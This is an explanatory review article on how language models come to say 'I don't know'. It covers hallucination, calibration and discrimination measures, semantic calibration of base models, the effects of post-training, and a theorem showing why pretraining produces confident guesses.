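# Whether language models can meaningfully say "I don't know", and where such statements come from

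## What a model does when it says "I don't know"

Large language models are the computer programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a user asks for a fact that the model lacks, the reply may admit this, or it may give a false answer in the same confident tone as a true one. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination. The same model can produce both kinds of reply about the same person. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name unknown to the model. It continued with "Pickleball, which is a paddle sport", and went on to describe the game. When the researchers instead asked the model, in its role as an assistant, to name his sport in one word,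 it responded with an apology and the statement "I cannot find a definitive record of a sports figure named Michael Batkin."

The prompt gave the model no records to search, though its apology reads like a report of a failed search. The same model supplied pickleball under a different prompt. This raises two separate questions, whether such a statement carries any information about what the model knows and where the habit of making it comes from.

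Lindsey and colleagues describe the pickleball run as the model "operating as a base model", meaning that they left out the formatting that marks a conversation between a human and an assistant. They used the same finished model for both runs, so the pair does not compare a model before and after some stage of its training. The prompts differed in wording as well as format. The pair shows that the training behind the apology did not remove the guessing, and that something in the prompt determines whether the model guesses or apologizes.

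### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and, at every point, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process is called next-token prediction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

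A model's probabilities become text through sampling. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) imagine a small model completing the sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in". It might give Sweden and Norway a probability of 0.4 each and Europe 0.2. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step for the next token. Over many runs, this model would name Sweden and Norway about equally often, and it would sound equally sure each time because the probabilities do not appear in the text.

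*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper that OpenAI's article summarises, reports the same thing with a real chatbot. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each reply gave a date with no sign of doubt, and the uncertainty showed only in the differences between them.

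Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. It may follow a question with an answer, another question, or a remark that nobody knows, depending on what its training text makes likely at that point. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In *AbstentionBench*, a large test of whether models decline to answer when they should, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) describe a typical sequence of supervised fine-tuning, then training on human feedback to make users more satisfied, then training on problems whose answers a program can check. Any of these steps could teach a model to write "I don't know" or teach it not to. Lindsey and colleagues attribute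 the Batkin apology to fine-tuning, which discourages guessing when the model acts in the character of the assistant.

### Four replies that look alike

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", which includes replies ranging from a flat "I don't know" to a cautious disclaimer. It distinguishes three reasons for abstaining: something is wrong with the question, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values. The wording of a reply is a poor guide to the reason behind it, so it helps to consider individual cases.

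Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by their co-author Josh Batson. Batson has written papers, but the model answered that it could not confidently name one. This is a knowledge refusal, in which a model declines to answer and gives lack of knowledge as its reason. Knowledge refusals are the main subject here.

Some questions have no answer as they stand. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses the question of when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which is ambiguous until somebody adds "2006". More knowledge would not help the model with either question. A good reply points out what is missing, which is a judgement about the question.

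The line between these two kinds is not always clear. Itai and colleagues classify "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" as a question beyond the model's knowledge and pair it with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. But they took the title from a collection of fictional material. A reader who knew every book ever printed would say that there is no such novel, which is a stronger claim than "I don't know". Many experiments on knowledge refusals use invented names to guarantee that the model has no answer to recall, but this blurs the difference between not knowing a fact and there being no fact to know.

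A hedge gives an answer but marks it as doubtful. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention and illustrate it with a reply in which the model first says it cannot answer and then suggests what the answer might be. Unlike a bare knowledge refusal, a hedge gives the user an answer to check.

Another kind of reply is the safety refusal, in which a model declines because it judges a request harmful. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, would not write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off a toxic gas. This refusal depends on the model knowing some chemistry rather than showing ignorance, yet it opens with "I apologize", as the replies about Batkin and Batson do.

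Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety may be similar inside the model as well as in wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of matched prompts, in which one version of a request might concern an invented person and another a real person's private details. For each kind of refusal, the study measured how the models' internal activity differed between declined and answerable prompts. The two differences pointed in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical, and diverged mainly in the later layers. The prompts were chosen because all six models handled them as intended, so the figures describe clear cases. They are still a reason not to assume that a model that has become more likely to decline has also become better at recognizing what it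 doesn't know.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

To admit ignorance in the right places, a model needs a signal that distinguishes them. Researchers usually look to confidence, the probability that a model gives its answer, which they estimate from the output probabilities or from the agreement among repeated samples. This differs from verbal confidence, the certainty a model states in words or numbers when a user asks for it. The probability of a single word can also be misleading. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that if a model gives "lakes" a probability of 5% after "Sweden has beautiful", the number is low because "cities" and "landscapes" would fit just as well, not because the model is uncertain whether the lakes are beautiful.

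Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, whose forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 60 are right, its accuracy is ten points below its confidence, so it is overconfident on those answers. If it gives another 300 answers at 90% confidence and 282 (94%) are right, it is underconfident on those by four points.

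Expected calibration error summarises such gaps in one number. It ignores the sign of each gap and averages the sizes, weighting every group by its share of the answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write it as follows, for *n* answers sorted into groups B₁, B₂ and so on:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

For the two groups above, the average gap is (100/400) × 0.10 + (300/400) × 0.04 = 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

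Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The common measure is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the example, 282 of the 342 right answers have 90% confidence, and 40 of the 58 wrong ones have 70%. The right answer has the higher confidence in about 57% of pairs and ties in about 38%. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.76.

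A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and the reverse is also possible. If the same model attached 85.5%, its average accuracy, to all 400 answers, its calibration error would drop to zero, but discrimination would fall to 0.5 because the figures would no longer show which answers to distrust. Finlay and colleagues warn of this case. If the model instead halved its original figures, to 35% and 45%, the ranking of its answers would not change and discrimination would stay at 0.76, but the calibration error would rise to 0.43. The ranking is more basic for deciding when to abstain, because a developer can correct figures that are consistently off but cannot recover a ranking that the figures never contained.

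A model can be perfectly calibrated without ever saying "I don't know". If it answers a thousand questions at 10% confidence and gets a hundred right, its confidence matches its accuracy, but it has made nine hundred false statements without expressing any doubt. Ahdritz and colleagues note that models before fine-tuning are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and a researcher can establish that from the probabilities alone, without the model ever abstaining. Kalai and colleagues mention the reverse case, a model that outputs "I don't know" whatever the prompt. It makes no factual errors, but it fails completely at modelling text. A designer or a training process has to set how confident the model must be to answer and what it should write when it is less confident, because calibration determines neither.

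### Where the statement could come from

The simplest explanation is that the model copies people. People write "I don't know" in interviews, letters and online forums, and a model that learns to predict such text learns where the phrase tends to appear. If copying were the whole explanation, the model would say "I don't know" where a human writer would have said it, whether or not the model could have produced the answer. Wen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found no research on abstention at the pretraining stage, so at that time the explanation rested more on intuition than on evidence.

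Developers may instead have taught the model to say "I don't know" in post-training. Wen and colleagues describe one method, in which Yang and co-workers (2023) replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tuned it on the result. The model abstained better afterwards, but it is unclear whether it had learned to connect the phrase with some internal sign of ignorance or to recognise which sorts of question call for it.

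The statement may also rest on an ability that nobody trained for directly. Ahdritz and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several openly available models to tell whether a model was unsure of the next word because it lacked knowledge or because the text was open-ended. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia articles also worked on computer code and foreign-language text. The models' activity thus contained information about their own ignorance, although nobody had trained them to report it. Researchers often call such abilities "emergent", which here means that they arose without direct training but can also mean that they appear only in larger models. Researchers disagree about how far next-token prediction can explain such abilities.

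These accounts can all be true at once, and they conflict only if someone claims that a single source fully explains the phrase, for instance that it is nothing but imitation. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features (patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept) that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They found these features with a tool trained only on the base model. By altering the same features in the chat version, they could make it decline questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it did not. They suggest that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, a model could learn the words "I don't know" from human text, develop the ability to tell when they apply without being trained to do so, and learn to connect the two in post-training.

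### Four tests of whether it means anything

"I don't know" has its ordinary English meaning no matter what produces it. Four tests bear on whether it also carries information about the model that produced it, and a model might pass some and fail others.

A model should say "I don't know" mostly about questions it would otherwise get wrong. A count of abstentions can't show whether it does. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. If the two models know about equally much, abstaining at random would have lost the newer one about half its right answers, leaving it with about 12% right. It got 22% right, so most of its abstentions must have been on questions it would have missed. This conclusion depends heavily on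 the assumption that the models know about equally much. A stricter test would make the same model answer the questions it had declined.

An internal state of uncertainty should also cause the statement. A model could decline every question that contains an unusual surname and be justified most of the time, without relying on any internal representation of uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty of the questions did. This is still a correlation. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the reply changes with it. Conversely, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, register internally that a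 problem has no solution and then fail to say so.

A model that has learned to admit ignorance about minor athletes should also admit it about minor enzymes. If it doesn't, it may have learned only a list of topics. Wen and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether this ability carries over to new subjects. Zhang and co-workers argued from their fine-tuning experiments that declining to answer is a skill independent of the task, while Feng and co-workers found that models with this kind of training struggled to generalise across domains.

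The remaining test is whether "I don't know" is about the model itself and not only the question. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues examined did almost perfectly on one set of "known unknowns", questions that nobody can answer, but very badly on medical questions with missing details. Success on the known unknowns is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a person who had never heard of the model could sort those questions correctly. A better test would use facts that some models know and others don't. If only one of two models had training text that covered an obscure footballer, only the other should reply "I don't know" to the same question about him. No fixed list of unanswerable questions can test for this, since the right reply depends on the model, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) treats it as an open problem in benchmark design.

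## How predicting text produces calibrated uncertainty

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of experiments at Anthropic that ended with a comparison of two models along these lines. The experiments examined how well base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could judge their own answers.

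"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" begins with multiple-choice questions. The prompt gave each option a letter, and the researchers read off the probability of each letter as the next token. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of these tests, and calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. The letters matter because a model that has to write out its answer divides its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and every other way of naming the same man. Rejecting every option is evidently harder for a model than comparing them. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

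For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability of "True", called P(True), helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% unless the prompt contained examples. P(True) improved on short questions when the prompt also showed five of the model's own attempts. For instance, when judging whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States, the model would see a list with Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each.

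Another experiment came closer to "I don't know" by leaving out the proposed answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. On new trivia questions this prediction, P(IK), was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had used bare questions. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

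P(IK) generalized only partly to other tasks. After the model was trained on trivia alone, the AUROC of P(IK) was 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on completing stories, where P(IK) was low for nearly every question. When the researchers added story completion and other tasks to the training, the AUROC for stories rose to 0.85, so the model could evidently learn to predict which stories it would complete correctly, though it had not learned this from trivia alone.

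A high P(IK) might also mean only that a question is easy in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different text and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the 650 questions that only it got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only model B got right. Model B's averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, so P(IK) carried little information specific to the model.

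### Measuring confidence in a meaning

These experiments either reduced the answer to a single token or trained the model to predict its success. They did not show whether a base model's confidence in its ordinary written answers is already calibrated, and if so why. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, an Apple study by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), examines both questions.

The method first samples 50 answers to the same question from the model's unmodified probabilities. A procedure called B then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fall into one group. For mathematics, B mostly extracts the final answer and compares it as text. For factual questions, a second language model reduces each reply to a short answer and judges which ones are equivalent.

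Suppose 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin. The model's semantic confidence is the share of the largest group, 70%, and its answer counts as right if Paris is right. The model is semantically calibrated if, across questions, such shares match how often the largest group's answer is right.

A related measure, semantic entropy, uses the shares of all the groups. Farquhar and co-workers popularised it in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. If pₖ is the share of group *k*, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is zero when all the samples mean the same thing and grows as their meanings spread out. The Paris example has an entropy of 1.16 bits. If the 15 replies outside the largest group had all meant Rome, the entropy would have been 0.88 bits, but the semantic confidence would still be 70%. Entropy is useful for ranking questions by how much the answers vary, but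 it isn't a probability, so researchers can't compare it directly with accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use the share of the largest group.

### Why miscalibration costs a model something

Pretraining does not involve grouping answers, so it is not obvious why a group's share of the answers should match its chance of being correct. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that begins with the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each piece of text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the loss is large when that probability is very low.

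Their example is a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. A simple rule would improve it. Whenever the model's favourite answer has 70% of the probability, reduce this to 60%, scaling down every wording of the answer equally, and scale up everything else to fill the gap. On the 60% of questions where the favourite is right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or about 0.154. On the remaining 40% it falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.288. The average change is

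0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023

The reduction in loss is small, but the rule uses only the model's confidence and how often it is wrong at that confidence, so it needs no new facts about the world. A target of 60%, the actual accuracy, reduces the loss the most. A model trained towards the lowest possible loss should already have made this improvement.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For a question *x*, let p(z | x) be the probability that the model writes the string *z*. Add up these probabilities over each group of strings with the same meaning, call the most probable group *k\**, and let c(x) be its total probability. If *y* is the reference answer, perfect calibration means that

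E[ 1{y is in k\*} − c(x) | c(x) ] = 0

where the term in curly brackets counts 1 if the reference answer belongs to the largest group and 0 if it doesn't. In words, among questions with the same confidence, the share of right answers equals that confidence.

Now consider every adjustment of the kind in the example. Each one multiplies the probability of the strings in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

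p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c(x))) if z is in k\*

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

Here τ can be any function with values between −1 and 1. Setting τ(0.7) to about −0.44 produces the shift from 70% to 60%. The theorem holds for every model, every way of grouping answers and every distribution of questions and answers:

the model is perfectly calibrated ⇔ E[−log p(y | x)] ≤ E[−log p′(y | x)] for every τ

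A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no adjustment in this family would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if these adjustments could lower its loss only slightly.

The reference answer *y* may be false. A base model learns from what people have written, so where people often repeat a mistake, the model gets low loss by being confident in that mistake. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues, however, had found their large models well calibrated on the same test when the prompt listed lettered options, so the format may matter here too.

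### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem describes a model with no easy improvements left but does not show that pretraining produces one. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it nearly does, at least for improvements that the model could easily learn. They base this on a result by Błasiok and co-workers, who showed that if a small network can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can hardly improve the lowest-loss network of a somewhat larger size. However, actual training may not find the lowest-loss network. The assumption also has to hold for trivia and arithmetic separately, not just on average over all the training text.

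The adjustment may also be hard to learn. The first token of an answer may be "The" or "It's", which could lead to any city. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, the model has to change the probabilities of its opening words, which requires estimating how likely each opening is to end in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has such estimates throughout its answer, a small added circuit can carry out the adjustment. The proof shows what a network can represent, but it is still a conjecture that the adjustment is easy to learn.

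Together, these steps lead to the study's main prediction that a base model should be semantically calibrated when it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. It does not need to identify the right answer. For example, it would be enough for a model with a poor grasp of geography to predict that it will name Paris about seven times in ten. Nakkiran and colleagues often write that such a model "knows" its distribution of answers, meaning that a small addition to the model could compute that distribution.

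The argument concerns the loss on text that the model has not seen. Developers of language models watch this loss and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that early versions of both language models and image classifiers were better calibrated, and that further training or fine-tuning improved accuracy only a little while making calibration considerably worse. Log loss therefore offers limited protection against miscalibration once training goes on too long or moves to a narrow set of examples.

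### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The models answered ordinary trivia questions (TriviaQA), factual questions selected for difficulty (SimpleQA), school word problems (GSM8K) and mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2). Each prompt contained five examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning.

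Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Even the models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and the study found no correlation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error. A small model knows less, but its sampled answers can vary widely, which implies low confidence in each one, and its accuracy is then about as low as that confidence.

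This differs from the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that calibration improves with size. They measured the probabilities that models gave to the letters labeling multiple-choice answers. Small models may have trouble using the letters at all, which would distort the results regardless of what the models knew about the subject. Small models also have semantic calibration, so it is emergent only in the sense that it arises without direct training.

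The largest group's share slightly overstates confidence on average when the same samples both select the group and determine its share. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true confidence is 50%, but in 50 samples chance will usually put one answer ahead, and the larger group's share averages about 56%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out this bias and addresses it by selecting the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. The bias is negligible when one answer is far ahead, so it matters most for the questions on which saying "I don't know" would be most useful.

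### What post-training and reasoning change

Many of the assistant versions in the Apple study were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident, with samples that agreed more often than their accuracy justified. The theory allows these models to be calibrated, but it gives no reason to expect this once training optimizes something other than the probability of text.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B at three stages of training: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions did better. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still uses the log loss, which penalizes excess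 confidence. DPO depends on the gap between two answers, and a model can widen that gap without its probabilities matching any frequency.

Other evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, used the average probability of an answer's tokens as confidence and found that every post-training stage of the open model Olmo2 impaired calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), however, in *Know When You're Wrong*, used supervised fine-tuning to reduce the calibration error of the assistant model Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034. Their training examples covered the tasks on which they tested it, which may partly explain the improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that reinforcement learning breaks calibration, but their ICLR 2026 version attributes the damage more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

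The original base model can sometimes correct for an assistant model's poor calibration. Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to its base model and used the base model's probabilities as confidence. On TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.03. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.25, so the base model's probabilities were not always reliable. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also reports that base models were better calibrated than their assistant versions on multiple-choice questions.

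Some of the damage that reinforcement learning from human feedback does to calibration may be fairly simple to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way was badly overconfident, but raising its sampling temperature to 2.5, which made all its probabilities less extreme, largely repaired its calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this kind of adjustment could not undo.

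Even base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering. In 50 attempts at a problem, for example, 30 might reach the right result while the other 20 go wrong in different ways. The semantic confidence is then 60%, but if this pattern is typical, the most common answer will be right on almost every problem. The same base models were calibrated on these datasets when they answered immediately, so mathematics alone was not the cause. Assistant models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition-level ones.

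The theory's explanation is that a model usually cannot predict its answer before working through a problem, which is why the working is useful. The model therefore lacks the estimate it would need to adjust its confidence from the first token.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition more directly on the school problems. They used Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. For each style of answer, they trained a small set of additional parameters so that the modified model would immediately give the final answers the original would have reached, right or wrong, in the same proportions. The more closely it could match those proportions, the better calibrated the original tended to be. This supports the theory, and the test predicts calibration without using the correct answers. But the result is a correlation from one model family and one dataset, and a third factor, such as the length of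 the reasoning, could affect both quantities.

### Agreement among samples in newer models

Most people use post-trained models, many of which reason at length before answering. Agreement among samples from these models still gives some indication of whether an answer is correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but notes that the level of agreement is not a probability of being correct.

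*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive but weak correlation (0.20 to 0.59) between agreement among a model's samples and correctness. One frontier model's answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of the samples agreed. The same confident errors often recurred under different prompts and, in a smaller check, in models from different companies. Taking more samples would not expose such errors because, as Wang and colleagues note, a model can give the same wrong answer every time. This must be rare across a whole set of questions if the model is calibrated, but calibration cannot show which of the unanimous answers are wrong.

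Researchers also disagree about whether agreement among sampled answers is a better measure of uncertainty than the model's stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that agreement consistently performed worse than verbal confidence in reasoning models, although both improved with more samples. Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on open questions, and their sampling method had lower calibration error than verbal confidence in the large majority of cases. The better choice seems to depend on the model and on the study's scoring method.

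Training can also target the spread of a model's answers directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and adds a further reward when right answers agree with one another and wrong ones differ. A model that repeats one wrong answer therefore receives less reward than a model that gives several different wrong answers.

### The confidence is in the spread of answers

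Semantic calibration describes many answers to the same question, but a user normally sees only one. In the Paris example, 15 of the 50 replies name Rome or Berlin, and they may sound as sure as the other 35. Because the replies themselves may express no doubt, a person or a program has to sample many of them, group them by meaning and count them to measure the uncertainty. A calibrated base model can also still state falsehoods, because it sometimes samples answers to which it gives little probability.

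Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of training might produce calibrated verbal confidence as well. If a model can predict how much its answers would vary before it writes one, it has internal information that could support an honest "I'm not sure". In both studies, however, models needed additional training to make that prediction. Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version of P(IK) in which the model stated in words, from 0% to 100%, how confidently it could answer. They hoped that examples in the prompt would help this version with unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they returned to the separate numerical output.

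*Position* (2026) proposes treating a stated confidence as the model's description of its own behaviour, which researchers can check. The model first states the probability *q* that it will answer a question correctly, and then answers the question many times. A scoring rule compares *q* with the results. One suitable rule is the average of (q − a)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. If 14 of 20 answers are right, a stated confidence of 70% gets the best possible score, 0.21, while 95% gets 0.27.

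## Why base models guess, and what their training text says about ignorance

If a calibrated base model's training text never mentioned a person's birthday, the model should spread its probability over the whole calendar. Sampling then produces a date that is nearly always wrong, although "I don't know" would have been true. Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to text leads to such errors, even when the text has no mistakes and includes many admissions of ignorance. They released the proof in September 2025 and included a revised version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*.

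### Judging statements and producing them

The proof connects producing valid text with judging whether a text is valid. The plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, are divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. Kalai and colleagues assume that every training text belongs to V. The trained model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.

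The judging task is a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". For every model and every error-free training distribution,

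err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold of 1/|E| and those texts' share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small for the same reason that it tends to make base models calibrated.

The factor of two comes from the test's half-and-half design. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Now suppose valid texts below the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution. The rule rejects them all, which adds 30% to err_iiv. A calibrated model must give 60% of its probability to texts below the threshold. At most |V| of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|,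 and errors make up the rest of the 60%.

In an example with birthdays, the bound nearly equals the real error rate. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a group of people's birthdays, and each date can be written only one way. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. The model gives every date the same probability, which is just below the threshold, so the rule rejects every test item and misclassifies half of them. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

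The bound is weak where valid texts follow a pattern that the model can learn. Spelling follows such patterns, so the model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and seldom misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen.

### What the facts that appear once reveal

A real corpus mentions some birthdays many times, some once and others never. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how much is missing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the corpus lacks. The model can only guess at those, so it should be wrong about birthdays at least 20% of the time. It may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others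 are missing.

The 20% is approximate because the exact bound also subtracts δ, 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million birthday statements, these corrections lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to under 8%. With a hundred million statements, the minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments largely support the relationship, but they also discuss a prominent kind of hallucination that it does not explain. Models often invent references, even though publications usually appear in many places, such as their authors' web pages and other papers' reference lists. The likely reason is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

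### Why admissions of ignorance do not remove the errors

The theorem already allows for admissions of ignorance in the training text, so including more of them would not necessarily stop a model from guessing. In the 2025 version, the examples of valid text include "I don't know Zdan's birthday", and each question has its own fixed probability of getting an answer in the training text instead of an abstention.

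Suppose that 60% of the texts responding to a question about an obscure person's birthday give the date and 40% say "I don't know". A calibrated model that has not learned the date will abstain 40% of the time and guess 60% of the time, so its error rate will be 59.8%. The bound is almost the same, at 59.5%. The rule accepts "I don't know" and rejects every date, so err_iiv is 0.3. There are now two valid replies and 364 wrong ones, so the bound is 2 × 0.3 − 2/364.

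A model that always abstained on this question would have a δ of 0.6 and a very large loss, because it would assign no probability to the dates that most of the texts give. The loss doesn't add a penalty for false dates or reward caution.

Under the same assumptions, a calibrated model that *had* learned the date would also abstain 40% of the time, because that is how often the training text abstains. Its "I don't know" would then carry no information about whether it knew the answer. Abstentions in real text are probably more informative, because people presumably admit ignorance more often about obscure subjects, and a model is also more likely to lack facts about these. A model could therefore abstain on roughly the right questions by copying people, without using any information about what it knows.

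Kalai and colleagues limit their claim of inevitable error to base models. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The program would be a poorly calibrated model of text, but post-training can move a model toward this behavior. Whether it does depends largely on how developers score the answers.

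### Whose uncertainty the text records

When someone writes "I don't know" in the training text, they are describing their own ignorance, not the model's. People who don't know the answer are also underrepresented in that text. They usually have no reason to reply to a question on a web forum, so most of the replies come from people who know the answer or think they do.

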